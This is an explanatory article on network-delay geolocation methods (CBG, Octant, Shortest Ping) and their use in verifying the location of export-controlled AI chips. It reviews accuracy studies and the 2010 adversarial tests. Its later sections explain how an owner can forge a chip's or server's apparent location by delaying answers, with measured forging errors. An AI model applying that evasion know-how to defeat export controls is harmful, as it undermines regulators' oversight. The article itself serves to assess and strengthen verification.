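# Delay-based internet geolocation under adversarial testing, and what it shows about locating AI chips

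## Locating a computer by network delay

Delay-based geolocation methods estimate a computer's location from the time it takes to answer messages sent from known places. Network researchers developed them in the early 2000s, mostly for websites. An advertiser might want to know a visitor's region, or a shop might want to question a purchase made from an unusual country. Governments and chip makers now have another use for these methods, which is locating AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A regulator who approves a sale to a permitted country would like to know, a year later, whether the chip is still there.

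AI chips are hard to track because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors can visit data centres, but visits are expensive and a determined smuggler can fool the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers set out dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines they had already shipped to China. Satellite positioning is precise but easier to fake than network delay, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

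The remaining method is timing, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner was the most viable and cost-effective of those they had reviewed, though with serious limitations. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in question, has built optional software on the same principle, as The Standard reported in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

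### The distance bound

The *target* is the computer or chip to be located. A *landmark* is a server at a known place that measures the delay to the target by sending it a short message and waiting for a reply. The time between sending the message and receiving the reply is the *round-trip time* (RTT), usually given in milliseconds (ms). The landmark does all the timing, so the target doesn't need an accurate clock.

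Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. This is the *fibre speed limit*. Let *d* be the shortest distance between landmark and target over the Earth's surface, and *v* the speed of the signal. The message must cover at least *d* on the way out and *d* again on the way back, so the RTT is at least 2*d*/*v*. Turned round, this gives

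*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

With *v* at 200 km per millisecond, each millisecond of RTT allows at most 100 km of distance, so a target with an RTT of 10 ms is at most 1,000 km away.

Sources use slightly different values of *v*. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of how independent supposedly separate internet routes are, puts the speed at 204,000 km per second, which raises the 1,000 km limit to 1,020 km. A much lower value is also defensible, because real traffic seldom gets near the speed of light in fibre. Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, cite earlier work in which 99.96% of measured paths were slower than four-ninths of the speed of light. At that speed, 10 ms allows only about 670 km. Ye and colleagues kept the higher speed because they wanted to rule out a location only when fibre could not carry the signal fast enough.

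An RTT sets a maximum distance to the target but no minimum. A target 1,000 km away cannot reply over fibre in less than 10 ms, but a target in the next street may take 10 ms, or even 100 ms, if its connection is slow. Short RTTs provide nearly all the information about location. An RTT of 100 ms gives a radius of 10,000 km, which covers about half the Earth's surface, so Ye and colleagues excluded longer RTTs from their tests of claimed locations.

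### From disks to a region

One RTT confines the target to a disk centred on the landmark. With several landmarks, the target must lie where all the disks overlap. This overlap, called the *feasible region*, is the set of all points whose distance from each landmark is no more than 100 km times that landmark's RTT in milliseconds. The procedure is called multilateration. GPS receivers also use it, but with much more accurate distance measurements.

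The invented RTTs below, between a target in Paris and landmarks in London, Frankfurt and Madrid, show how each disk helps narrow down the target's location.

| Landmark | RTT | Radius of disk | True distance to Paris | A city that only this disk rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5 ms | 500 km | about 345 km | Lyon |
| Frankfurt | 7 ms | 700 km | about 480 km | Rennes |
| Madrid | 13 ms | 1,300 km | about 1,050 km | Amsterdam |

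Paris passes all three tests, as it must. Lille, Luxembourg City and London also pass, London because a target there with a slow connection could produce the same delays. The feasible region covers parts of Britain, France, Belgium and Luxembourg. If an export licence named France alone, these three measurements would show that the chip was not in China, but not whether it was still in France.

Many users want a single point rather than a region. The usual choice is the centroid, the point at which a flat sheet cut to the region's shape would balance. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) introduced this procedure for the internet as constraint-based geolocation (CBG). CBG finds the points where two circles cross inside all the other disks, joins them into a polygon and computes the polygon's centroid. In the example, the centroid falls near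 Beauvais, about 75 km north of the true location, Paris. This distance is the *location error*. The centroid is only a reasonable guess, because the measurements do not make Beauvais any more likely than Lille.

More landmarks usually shrink the region, and three are often far too few. Ye and colleagues used 42 landmarks in 29 countries to time connections from computers that were scanning the internet, and worked out a feasible region for each of 56,112 addresses. They gave each region's size as the radius of a disk with the same area. The median radius was 7,442 km for addresses timed by only three or four landmarks, 1,039 km for those timed by 10 to 19, and 427 km for those timed by 20 or more. These regions were smaller than the plain fibre limit would give because Ye and colleagues, like Gueye and colleagues before them, first fitted a tighter rule for turning delay into distance. A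 tighter rule can underestimate distances. For another 6,818 addresses the disks had no point in common, so at least one disk must have been too small.

The method also depends on the landmarks being where their operators say they are. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), 169 landmarks got an answer from a cloud machine, and one of them reported a round-trip time under a millisecond, although its registered position was too far away for a signal to make the trip that quickly. The registered position was wrong, and a disk drawn around it would have excluded the machine's true location.

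### What a delay is made of

Four things use up time between the landmark's question and the target's answer.

*Propagation delay* is the time a signal takes to travel along the cable, which equals the cable's length divided by the signal's speed. *Transmission delay* is the time a device takes to put a message's bits onto the line. It depends on the size of the message and the capacity of the link. A full-size packet of 1,500 bytes takes 12 ms at one megabit per second and about a microsecond at ten gigabits per second. *Processing delay* is the time routers take to read the packet and choose its next hop, plus the time the target takes to compose a reply. *Queueing delay* is the time the packet waits while a router handles other traffic.

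Only propagation delay grows with distance. The other three delays depend on equipment and congestion, and a slow home connection can add more to an RTT than crossing a border does. Because the distance formula treats the whole RTT as travel time, each millisecond of the other delays adds 100 km to the radius of the disk.

Propagation delay depends on the length of the cable, which is longer than the straight-line distance because cables follow coasts, railways and roads. Dainotti (2022), in *CS 8803 Internet Data Science*, a university course, points out that network operators choose routes based on bandwidth and their business relations with one another, so a packet may pass a nearby exchange and change networks at a distant one. Gueye and colleagues found a clear case in the north-western United States. From all their other American landmarks, the delays to the hosts in Pullman, Washington,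 and Bozeman, Montana, equalled the delay to the host in Seattle plus a constant 10 ms and 15 ms respectively. Traffic from the east apparently went past Bozeman to the Pacific coast and then came back.

To reduce the effect of congestion, a landmark times the same target many times and keeps the smallest RTT, which comes from the moment when the queues were emptiest. Every measurement gives a valid upper limit on the distance, and the smallest gives the tightest limit, so there is no reason to average. *WHEREIS* (2026), a study that checks where internet address blocks are in use, takes the smallest RTT from three messages sent from each of 20 places. Ye and colleagues took the smallest RTT over all the connections that a landmark received from an address in 20 days.

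Taking the minimum of repeated measurements removes only the delay that varies. If every packet detours through Seattle, the minimum still includes that detour, along with any constant delay from a slow access link. The kind of message also matters, because some equipment gives low priority to pings, the small test messages that most measurements use. Ye and colleagues timed the same computers on connections the computers had opened and with messages the researchers sent, and the results differed by a median of 2.8 ms. The choice of message alone therefore changed the radius on the map by a median of 280 km.

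### Signed answers

An ordinary ping does not prove which chip answered it, because any machine that receives the message can reply. A *challenge-response* protocol provides that proof. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work for AI chips. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark, and the landmark sends it a challenge. The chip signs its response with a private key that no other chip holds. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the response took. If the challenge is a fresh random number, nobody can prepare the signature in advance, so the chip cannot send a correct response before the challenge arrives.

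In *attestation*, a device uses a key held in its hardware to prove facts about itself to a remote party, usually including which device it is and what software it is running. Here, an *attested accelerator* is an AI chip that can do this. Some chips already can. Intel, for example, documents a service in which software on the server collects evidence from an Nvidia chip through the chip's driver and sends it to Intel for checking. To locate a chip by timing, it is enough that the chip can reliably attest to its own identity, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in verification.

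A signature shows that something holding the key answered this particular challenge, and the RTT limits how far away that something was. Signing takes time, and any of that time the landmark cannot account for makes the disk larger, so 2 ms of unaccounted signing time adds 200 km to the radius. The RTT limits the distance to the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who managed to read the key could load it onto another chip in a permitted country and have that one answer.

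### Accuracy and reliability

Gueye and colleagues assumed that the target responds to measurements in the same way as the landmarks. This was reasonable for their purposes, since the owners of the hosts they located had nothing to gain by interfering. Tests under this assumption measure a method's *accuracy*, meaning how small its location error is for a target that cooperates. A regulator needs to know whether the result is still *reliable* when the target's owner knows how the method works and wants it to fail. Good accuracy figures do not establish this, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

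In the Paris example, the target can move the centroid by delaying its answers, but it cannot make the region exclude Paris that way. Suppose the target waits an extra 10 ms before it answers London, and answers Frankfurt and Madrid as before. The London disk grows from 500 km to 1,500 km and no longer excludes anything that the other two allow. The centroid moves from Beauvais to somewhere near Dijon, roughly 300 km to the south-east, but the larger region still contains Paris.

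Answering early is much harder. A target in Lyon, 735 km from London, needs at least 7.35 ms to answer a London landmark over fibre, so it cannot imitate the 5 ms that came from Paris. But radio signals in air travel at nearly the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and a perfectly straight radio link between the two cities would lower the minimum to 4.9 ms. O'Gara and colleagues therefore worry more about fast answers than slow ones, and name satellite links and private cables as ways for an owner to answer faster than the ordinary internet allows. For slow answers, they suggest that the regulator can assume a chip is in a forbidden place if the measurements cannot rule it out. An honest owner with a congested connection would then fail the test too.

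## Accuracy when the target cooperates

The fibre speed limit never makes a disk too small, but it usually makes the disk much larger than necessary. Researchers who wanted smaller location errors therefore fitted tighter rules to measured delays, a step called *calibration*. A tighter rule gives a smaller feasible region and a better guess at the target's position but, unlike the speed limit, a rule fitted to some computers can be wrong for others.

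### The best line

CBG calibrates by having the landmarks measure delays to each other. Their operators know where they are, so every measurement pairs a true distance with a delay. A landmark with 40 peers gets 40 such pairs, which form a scattered cloud on a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical. Gueye and colleagues reasoned that congestion, detours and slow connections can only add to a delay, so the most informative points lie along the cloud's lower edge. An ordinary regression line through the middle of the cloud would turn about half of the delays into distances that are too short.

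Each landmark therefore fits a *best line* under its own cloud:

RTT = *b* + *m* × *d*

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres, *m* is the number of milliseconds that each kilometre adds, and *b* is a fixed delay that appears at any distance, for instance because of a slow access link. The line must lie on or below every point. In addition, *b* cannot be negative and *m* cannot be less than 0.01 ms per kilometre, which is the fibre speed limit. Of all the lines that satisfy these conditions, CBG uses the one closest to the points, which a computer can find by linear programming. To turn a target's RTT into a maximum distance, the landmark reads the line the other way:

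*d* ≤ (RTT − *b*) / *m*

The table gives invented delays for the London landmark of the Paris example, measured to five other landmarks.

| Landmark | Distance from London | Smallest RTT | RTT on the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 320 km | 4.5 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Dublin | 460 km | 9 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Frankfurt | 640 km | 10 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Milan | 960 km | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Madrid | 1,260 km | 20 ms | 16.3 ms |

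The best line touches the points for Brussels and Milan. It rises by 8 ms over the 640 km between those points, so *m* is 0.0125 ms per kilometre, and *b* is 0.5 ms. After the first half-millisecond, each millisecond of RTT allows 80 km instead of 100.

The Paris target replied to London in 5 ms. The fibre speed limit gave a disk with a radius of 500 km around London, and the best line reduces the radius to (5 − 0.5) / 0.0125, or 360 km. The smaller disk still includes Paris, which is 345 km from London, but no longer includes Luxembourg City, which is about 490 km away.

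Suppose, though, that the Paris computer had a slightly better connection and answered in 4.7 ms. The best line would then allow only 336 km, and Paris would fall outside the disk. That response time is physically possible, since light in fibre could make the trip in 3.45 ms, but it is faster than expected from the London landmark's calibration data.

Each landmark fits its own line because some have better connections than others, and it refits the line as routes change. Refitting once a day is probably enough. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) compared a full day of delays among several hundred landmarks and found that the smallest RTTs in any hour had a correlation of at least 99.5% with those in any other hour.

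CBG then draws the disks and returns the centroid of their overlap. If some disks are too small, the disks may have no point in common, in which case CBG gives no answer and the user knows that something went wrong. Or they may still overlap in a region that excludes the target, in which case CBG returns a wrong answer that looks correct. Gueye and colleagues considered both outcomes very unlikely with enough landmarks.

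### The 2004 results

Gueye and colleagues tested CBG on two existing collections of delays. The European collection came from 42 hosts in a measurement project of RIPE, an internet coordination body. Each host had a GPS receiver, so its position was certain, and the delays covered ten weeks from December 2002. The American collection came from 95 hosts in a similar project and covered a single day, 30 January 2003. For each pair of hosts, they used the 2.5th percentile of the measured delays. They treated each host in turn as the target and the others in its collection as landmarks.

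| | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 42 | 95 |
| Median location error | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean location error | 78 km | 182 km |
| 80% of location errors were below | 134 km | 277 km |
| 80% of feasible regions were below about | 10,000 square km | 100,000 square km |
| Share of regions below 1,000 square km | 65% | 25% |

A region of 10,000 square km has the same area as a disk with a radius of 56 km. For 100,000 square km, slightly more than the area of Portugal, the radius is 178 km. The true regions were a little larger than these figures, because CBG measures a polygon with straight sides and the real region curves out beyond those sides.

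These errors were clearly smaller than those of earlier methods. The main earlier method, GeoPing, placed a target at the landmark with the most similar pattern of delays, so it could only return the position of a landmark. On the same data, methods of that kind had median errors of about 100 km in Europe and 150 km in the United States.

Detours like the one through Seattle produced some of the largest regions. In Europe, the delays to Porto matched those to Lisbon plus 5 ms, apparently because Porto's traffic passed through Lisbon. CBG could place the Porto host only within a rough circle around Lisbon, with an area of about 57,000 square km. Extra landmarks in Germany or Britain would not have helped, since their messages would have taken the same last stretch of cable.

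The feasible region contained the target in every case, which Gueye and colleagues took as confirmation that CBG does not underestimate distances. But by their description, they fitted each landmark's line once, to its delays to all the other hosts, before treating any of those hosts as targets. Every line therefore already lay on or below the target's own point, so every disk had to include the target and the test could not have produced a region that missed it.

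### Targets outside the calibration data

Later tests found many failures. In *Octant*, Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer (2007) ran CBG, which they call GeoLim, on 51 North American servers of PlanetLab, a shared research network with many machines at universities. The disks had no point in common for about 30% of the targets. Ye and colleagues tested strangers' computers, which therefore played no part in the calibration, and found no overlap for 11%. They suggest two main causes: some targets had faster paths than any between the 42 landmarks, and some addresses belonged to several machines in different places.

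These failures were more common with more landmarks. In Ye and colleagues' data, the share of addresses with no overlap rose from 7% with three or four landmarks to 36% with 20 or more, and Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern. The region is the overlap of all the disks, so a single disk that is too small can exclude the target or leave no region at all. If each of 50 disks had an independent 0.7% chance of being too small, the chance that all 50 included the target would be 0.993^50, or about 70%, and the method would fail for almost a third of targets.

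Using the plain fibre speed limit gives a larger region but avoids the problem, provided the landmarks' recorded positions are right and the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Under those conditions, adding landmarks can only help.

Calibrated rules also go out of date as networks improve. The limit of four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond, dates from 2006. When Cho and colleagues calibrated a speed limit on landmarks operating in December 2022, the fastest pair reached 153 km per millisecond. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 2006 figure leaves out a few of the fastest paths and the 2022 figure is a maximum, but Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to faster networks. An inspector still using the 2006 figure would reject some honest computers on good connections.

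### Octant

Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer designed Octant to produce smaller regions with fewer failures. It replaces each disk with a ring, whose edges are the minimum and maximum distances that a landmark's calibration makes plausible for the measured delay. A long delay therefore suggests that the target is far away. No physical law supports the ring's inner edge, since a slow connection or a deliberate wait can make a nearby target look distant.

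To limit the harm from slow connections, Octant estimates how much delay each computer adds at its own end, which Wong and colleagues call its height. It first subtracts the part that distance explains from each RTT measured between landmarks. If this leaves 5 ms between landmarks A and B, 7 ms between A and C, and 8 ms between B and C, the heights must be 2 ms for A, 3 ms for B and 5 ms for C. Octant estimates the target's height in a similar way and adjusts the rings to allow for it.

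Octant also locates the routers along the path, many of which have a city in their names, and uses them as extra landmarks. A router one hop from the target narrows down the target's position much more than a server across the continent does. This helps when traffic takes a detour. Wong and colleagues describe traffic that travelled about 800 miles (1,300 km) between Cornell University and homes less than a mile away in Ithaca, New York.

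Octant weights each ring, giving less weight to rings from landmarks that measured long delays, and keeps the areas with the highest total weight. One bad ring therefore cannot rule out every location. Octant can also exclude oceans and thinly populated land.

Wong and colleagues gave their results in miles. The figures here are in kilometres.

| Method | Median error, 51 PlanetLab servers | Worst error, same servers | Median error, 53 public servers |
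|---|---|---|---|
| Octant | 35 km | 278 km | 40 km |
| CBG | 143 km | 620 km | 90 km |
| GeoPing | 109 km | 1,724 km | 249 km |
| GeoTrack (router names only) | 156 km | 4,360 km | 80 km |

Octant's median error of 22 miles (35 km) corresponds to about 0.17 ms of one-way travel in straight fibre. Real routes are far too irregular for delays to distant landmarks alone to have produced such a result. When Wong and colleagues switched off Octant's features one at a time, location errors grew most when it could not use routers.

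The weights mattered more for whether the region contained the target. With more than 15 landmarks, Octant's regions contained it over 90% of the time on average, far more often than CBG's, but up to one region in ten still missed it. That error rate is tolerable for advertising, but a regulator who treated the region as proof would wrongly accuse up to one in ten honest owners.

### The nearest landmark

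*Topology-based geolocation*, which Ethan Katz-Bassett and colleagues published in 2006, also uses the routers on the path. It starts with the region where the target could be, given the speed limit in fibre. It then measures the delays between neighbouring routers and looks for the router and target positions that best fit the measurements. Wong and colleagues point out that reducing the errors for the routers, whose locations are not the goal, can make the target's estimated location less accurate.

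The more lasting result of that work was that a method's error is rarely smaller than the distance to the nearest landmark, as *Towards Geolocation of Millions of IP Addresses* (Hu, Heidemann and Pradkin, 2012) summarises it. Longer paths contain more detours and congested routers, and even clever modelling corrects little of the resulting error. Cho and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that distance is no longer the main influence on delay once a one-way trip takes more than 30 ms.

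Hu and colleagues wanted to locate all of the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses allocated under IPv4, the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems. Timing each one from hundreds of landmarks would have produced too much traffic, so they asked how few landmarks would do. They began with 400 PlanetLab servers as landmarks and computers at 25 universities as targets. Their main method was Shortest Ping, which assigns the target the position of the landmark with the smallest RTT.

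Across 10,000 random sets of five landmarks, the median error ranged from below 42 km for the best set to above 4,000 km for the worst. The sets were all the same size, so the difference came from which landmarks they contained. Using all 400 landmarks reduced the median error to about 12 km. For a target at New York University, the correlation between a set's smallest RTT and its location error was 0.88 for Shortest Ping and 0.71 for CBG.

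They then built a selection procedure on this result. All 400 landmarks measure the delay to three addresses in a block of 256, and only the ten closest landmarks measure the rest. On 18 blocks with known locations, using ten landmarks instead of 400 made little difference to accuracy. Shortest Ping, the simpler method, had a median error of 105 km with either number. CBG's median error was 231 km with ten and 208 km with 400.

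This explains why studies disagree about how many landmarks are enough. Gueye and colleagues found that the mean error levelled off at about 30 landmarks in both of their collections, and Octant did nearly as well with 20 as with 50. Both studies covered a single well-connected area, where even a small set was likely to include a landmark fairly near the target. Landmark counts from Western Europe are therefore a poor guide to how many a regulator would need in Central Asia.

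### What "tens of kilometres" leaves out

The 2004 mean errors were much larger than the medians, 78 km against 22 km in Europe, which happens when a minority of targets have very large errors. Those large errors matter most for a border test, though a user who wants typical performance can ignore them.

A regulator might reject an honest data centre if its estimated location falls outside the permitted country. If the data centre is 100 km inside the border, the median European error of 22 km is too small to cause this. But a fifth of the European hosts had errors of more than 134 km, which would put the estimate across the border if the error pointed toward it. For a site 20 km from the border, even the median error could do so.

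Errors of this size don't matter when the forbidden place is far away. Weinberg (2018), who tested whether proxy servers were in their advertised countries, notes that a server known to be somewhere in Belgium, the Netherlands or Germany is certainly not in North Korea.

Rare failures are also hard to measure in small samples. If a method made no mistakes on 95 randomly chosen hosts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 42 hosts, the figure is about 7%. A regulator checking 1,000 sites could not tell from samples of this size whether to expect 30 false alarms or none.

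The hosts were also not randomly chosen. Researchers need targets whose true positions they know, so for years they used machines run by other researchers. Gueye and colleagues warned that their hosts were in well-connected, continuous networks and urged caution in applying the results elsewhere. Hu and colleagues likewise expected their results for university hosts to be better than results for the internet at large.

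In their data, with the same 400 landmarks and the same method, the median error was about 12 km for the universities and 105 km for the 18 address blocks. Thirteen of the 25 universities hosted PlanetLab servers, so a landmark could have been on the same campus as the target. If the errors for those 13 were small, the median would be small too, however badly the method did on the other 12.

Screening the test data can also make a method look more accurate than it is. For the test on 53 public servers, Wong and colleagues relied on locations published by the servers' owners, some of which were wrong. They dropped any server whose published location would have required data to travel faster than light does in fibre, or disagreed with a commercial database. This was a sensible way to remove errors, but it may also have removed servers that were unusually hard to locate.

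The bias towards universities may matter less for AI chips than for home computers, because most AI chips are in data centres, whose fast connections are more like a university's than a home broadband line. The bias towards Europe and North America is more serious, because a regulator also has to look for smuggled chips where landmarks are scarce.

### Replications and current accuracy

In the spring of 2018, according to a note on the web page for the 2004 CBG paper by Gueye and colleagues, students in a Stanford University class replicated the paper's 2006 journal version and obtained the same results. This supports the claim that CBG works well on hosts like those in the original study, but does not show whether it works as well in other places or on other kinds of host.

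More ambitious accuracy claims have held up less well. *Towards Street-Level Client-Independent IP Geolocation* (Wang, Burgener and colleagues, 2011) reported a median error of 690 metres and described this as 50 times better than the best earlier system. The method gets a very large number of landmarks from businesses and universities that host a web server on their own premises and publish their street address on the website. It uses CBG to find a broad region, narrows that region using the web servers inside it, and gives the target the position of the closest server.

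In *Replication*, Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues (2023) tested this method and the large-scale 2012 method on the current internet, using public measurement networks. They could not reach street-level accuracy with this method or locate millions of addresses with the 2012 one. Part of the problem is that the 2012 method uses three addresses to represent each block of 256, assuming that addresses in a block are near each other. Cho and colleagues report that two 2023 studies, including Darwich and colleagues', found that this assumption no longer holds.

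Accuracy still depends on nearby landmarks. According to Cho and colleagues, Darwich and colleagues found that a few landmarks near the target are enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres. That accuracy is possible only where someone has placed landmarks.

The public supply of landmarks is very uneven. Cho and colleagues used 780 landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network. They chose its larger machines, called anchors, over its far more numerous probes, cheap devices that volunteers may move without telling anyone.

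| Continent | Landmarks | Countries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 438 | 36 |
| North America | 149 | 9 |
| Asia | 122 | 31 |
| South America | 28 | 8 |
| Oceania | 25 | 3 |
| Africa | 18 | 9 |

Cho and colleagues tested how many of the 780 landmarks they needed. For each of 559 commercial proxy servers, they checked whether the delays were consistent with the country its operator claimed. Fourteen randomly chosen landmarks gave the same verdict as the full set for 90% of the servers. Reaching 95% took 50 landmarks, reaching 97.5% took about 180, and random selection matched every verdict only when it used all 780. When they instead picked 100 at random and then added landmarks from different network operators and distant places, they matched every verdict with 280.

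The easy cases thus needed very few landmarks, while the last few per cent depended on particular ones. In every disagreement, the smaller set accepted a server that the full set had rejected, because removing a landmark can only remove a reason to reject a claim. Using fewer landmarks to save money in a chip inspection would therefore mean more false acceptances. Even the full set of 780 landmarks can miss a false claim, so agreement with it does not show that a result is correct.

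The most recent figures, from Ye and colleagues in August 2026, are for ordinary internet addresses rather than research hosts. They did not know where the computers were, so they could report the size of each region but not the location error. Among addresses timed by three or four landmarks, only 2% of the regions they obtained had a radius of 250 km or less. With 20 or more landmarks the share was 39%, but that leaves out addresses for which the disks did not overlap. When those are included, CBG narrowed the location to within 250 km for only about a quarter of the addresses timed by 20 or more landmarks.

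## Late answers and false routes

The accuracy tests assumed that a target answers as promptly as it can. *Dude, where's that IP?*, published by Gill, Ganjali and colleagues in August 2010, dropped that assumption and measured how far a dishonest owner could shift a computer's apparent location. They tested CBG and a method that, like Octant, also uses the routers on the path. Bernard Wong, one of the four authors, had helped design Octant.

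Gill and colleagues had websites and cloud computing in mind. Streaming and gambling sites have to keep out customers from some countries. A cloud customer may need its data to stay in one country, while the provider could save money by moving the work to a cheaper one. The researchers reviewed the published accuracy figures, which ranged from 35 to 194 km, and judged them good enough to place a machine within a country. But all of those figures came from tests on machines whose operators had no reason to interfere.

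The *forging error* measures the owner's success. It is the distance between the place where the owner wanted the target to appear and the place the method returned. A forging error of zero means the owner had complete control over the result. The location error may still be large, which would suit a dishonest owner.

### What the owner can do

Gill and colleagues considered two kinds of owner. The weaker one resembles a home user with a program that delays answers. It can only make the target answer late, though it can choose a different delay for each landmark. The stronger one resembles a cloud provider. It has many internet addresses and a private network that joins the internet in several distant places, so it can also show the landmarks routers and links that do not exist. Both know which method the landmarks use and every landmark's address and position.

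The threat model assumes that the landmarks are honest, that the owner cannot break into them, and that the owner can interfere only with traffic on links connected directly to its own machines. The owner therefore cannot corrupt the calibration, because the landmarks calibrate by timing each other. Gill and colleagues concluded that an owner in this position can lengthen an RTT but never shorten it.

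The other assumption is that the landmarks' messages reach the real target. Otherwise the owner could leave a relay at the intended location to answer the landmarks, and even a perfect analysis of the delays would locate only the relay. Gill and colleagues suggest putting a secret key inside the rented machine so that nothing else can answer for it. An owner could still run a copy of the machine at the intended location, but a provider that cheats to avoid running machines there would gain nothing from this.

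Small lies are hard to detect because congestion and indirect routes also delay honest answers. When a landmark measures a few extra milliseconds, the measurement doesn't reveal their cause.

The cloud provider has no advantage over the home user in deceiving CBG. CBG uses only the total RTT to each landmark, not the route, so false routers do not affect its estimate.

### Why a late answer only enlarges a disk

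Suppose a landmark's best line turns an honest RTT into a radius of *r* = (RTT − *b*) / *m*. If the target waits an extra *w* milliseconds before it answers, the landmark calculates

*r*′ = (RTT + *w* − *b*) / *m* = *r* + *w* / *m*

The wait *w* cannot be negative and *m* is always positive, so *r*′ is never smaller than *r*. The new disk has the same centre as the honest disk and therefore covers it. This holds for every landmark, so the new feasible region, where all the new disks overlap, contains the honest one. If the honest region included the target's true location, the new region does too.

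CBG can still return a wrong answer, because the centroid moves when the disks grow unevenly, as in the Paris example. In a simplified case, two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and the target is on the straight line between them, 300 km from the western one. If each landmark overestimates the target's distance by 50 km, the western disk reaches the 350 km mark and the eastern disk reaches back to the 250 km mark. The feasible region is the 100 km between those marks, and its midpoint is the target's true position because both disks grew by the same amount.

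The owner wants the target to appear at the 700 km mark. A machine actually there would produce a region from 650 to 750 km. The target can extend the western disk to 750 km by waiting before it answers. But the eastern disk keeps its radius of 750 km, because shrinking it to the required 350 km would mean answering early. The region therefore runs from 250 to 750 km. CBG returns its midpoint, the 500 km mark, which leaves a forging error of 200 km.

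In this example, an attempted move of *x* km produces a forging error of *x*/2 km and a region 100 + *x* km long, so a longer move misses by more and leaves a larger region. Real maps have two dimensions and dozens of landmarks, which changes the proportions, but a move always requires some disks to shrink, which they cannot do.

The forgery's accuracy also depends on how well the owner knows the calibration. Suppose the western landmark's best line allows 80 km for each millisecond of RTT, but the owner assumes the fibre speed limit of 100 km. The owner will add too little delay, and the disk will grow by 320 km instead of 400. The region then ends at 670 km and its midpoint is at 460 km, so the forging error rises from 200 to 240 km. However, the forgery is harder to notice because the region is shorter, at 420 km instead of 500.

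The same geometry makes it hard for a target outside an area with landmarks to appear to be inside it. To pass for a machine in Chicago, a machine in Madrid would have to answer all the American landmarks early to shrink their disks. New York is about 5,770 km from Madrid, so a New York landmark cannot get an answer over fibre in less than about 58 ms, and its disk covers nearly 100 million square km. Other American landmarks are mostly further from Madrid and reduce that area only a little. CBG might still return a point in America, since the centroid of such a large region is a poor guide to the target's location, but the region would include Madrid and be much larger than the region for a machine in Chicago.

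Gill and colleagues therefore advise putting landmarks inside an area to stop outsiders from appearing to be there. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* likewise concludes that enforcement for AI chips needs honest landmarks close to where the chip should be.

### How far late answers moved the target

To measure the effect, Gill and colleagues collected real delays between 50 PlanetLab servers in North America and ran CBG on them in a simulator. Each server served in turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks. They tried to make each target appear in 50 other places, all universities, 40 in the United States and ten outside North America. This gave 2,500 attempts, 2,000 of them within North America. They ran the test twice, first for owners who assumed the fibre speed limit and then for owners who knew every landmark's best line.

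| Attempts within North America | Owner assumes the fibre speed limit | Owner knows the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Median forging error | 1,143 km | 671 km |
| Increase in median forging error per km of attempted move | 0.70 km | 0.40 km |
| Target moved within 45 degrees of the intended direction | 74% | 91% |
| Canadian targets placed in the United States | 65% | 89% |

If an owner did nothing, the forging error would roughly equal the length of the attempted move, which had a median of 1,379 km. Compared with doing nothing, late answers based on the fibre speed limit reduced the typical error by only about a sixth, while knowing the calibration reduced it by about half. As in the example on a line, the error grew in proportion to the length of the move.

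An error of 671 km is about half the width of Texas. Gill and colleagues concluded that an owner who knows the calibration could sometimes make a target appear to be in a particular American state. Delaying answers can produce smaller errors than either median. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) almost doubled the accuracy with which targets could fake their locations using delay alone.

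A forged location can be much less precise and still fall in the intended country if that country is large. The Canadian targets appeared to be in the United States in 65% of attempts, even though the typical forgery missed by hundreds of kilometres, because a point 700 km from the intended American university is often still in the country. That figure comes from only three computers, each of which tried 40 American locations. Many Canadian universities are also close to the border, where CBG's ordinary errors could put a machine on the wrong side even without added delay. Gill and colleagues do not report how often CBG placed these three computers in the United States when they added no delay, so some of the 65% may not be due to the delay.

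Attempts to appear outside North America failed. The smallest forging error was 4,947 km, and the intended locations were more than 5,000 km away, so even the best attempt achieved very little. The landmarks were all in North America, and a target has to answer every one of them much later to imitate a machine on another continent. The disks then all become huge, the region spreads out in every direction, and its centroid stays near the landmarks.

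This result depends on where the landmarks were. With landmarks on several continents, a target would have some disks it could enlarge and others it could not shrink, as it did within North America. The test therefore does not show that late answers can never move a target's estimated location across an ocean.

### Region size as an alarm

A late answer never shrinks the region and usually enlarges it, so the user can treat an unusually large region as a warning. In the test, regions often became tens or hundreds of times larger when the target delayed its answers. Gill and colleagues proposed discarding any result with a region above a fixed size, and tried a limit of 1,000,000 square km, roughly the area of Texas and California combined. A disk of that area has a radius of 564 km.

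| Attempts within North America | Share that passed the limit |
|---|---|
| Owner assumes the fibre speed limit, all moves | 36% |
| Owner assumes the fibre speed limit, moves under 1,000 km | 74% |
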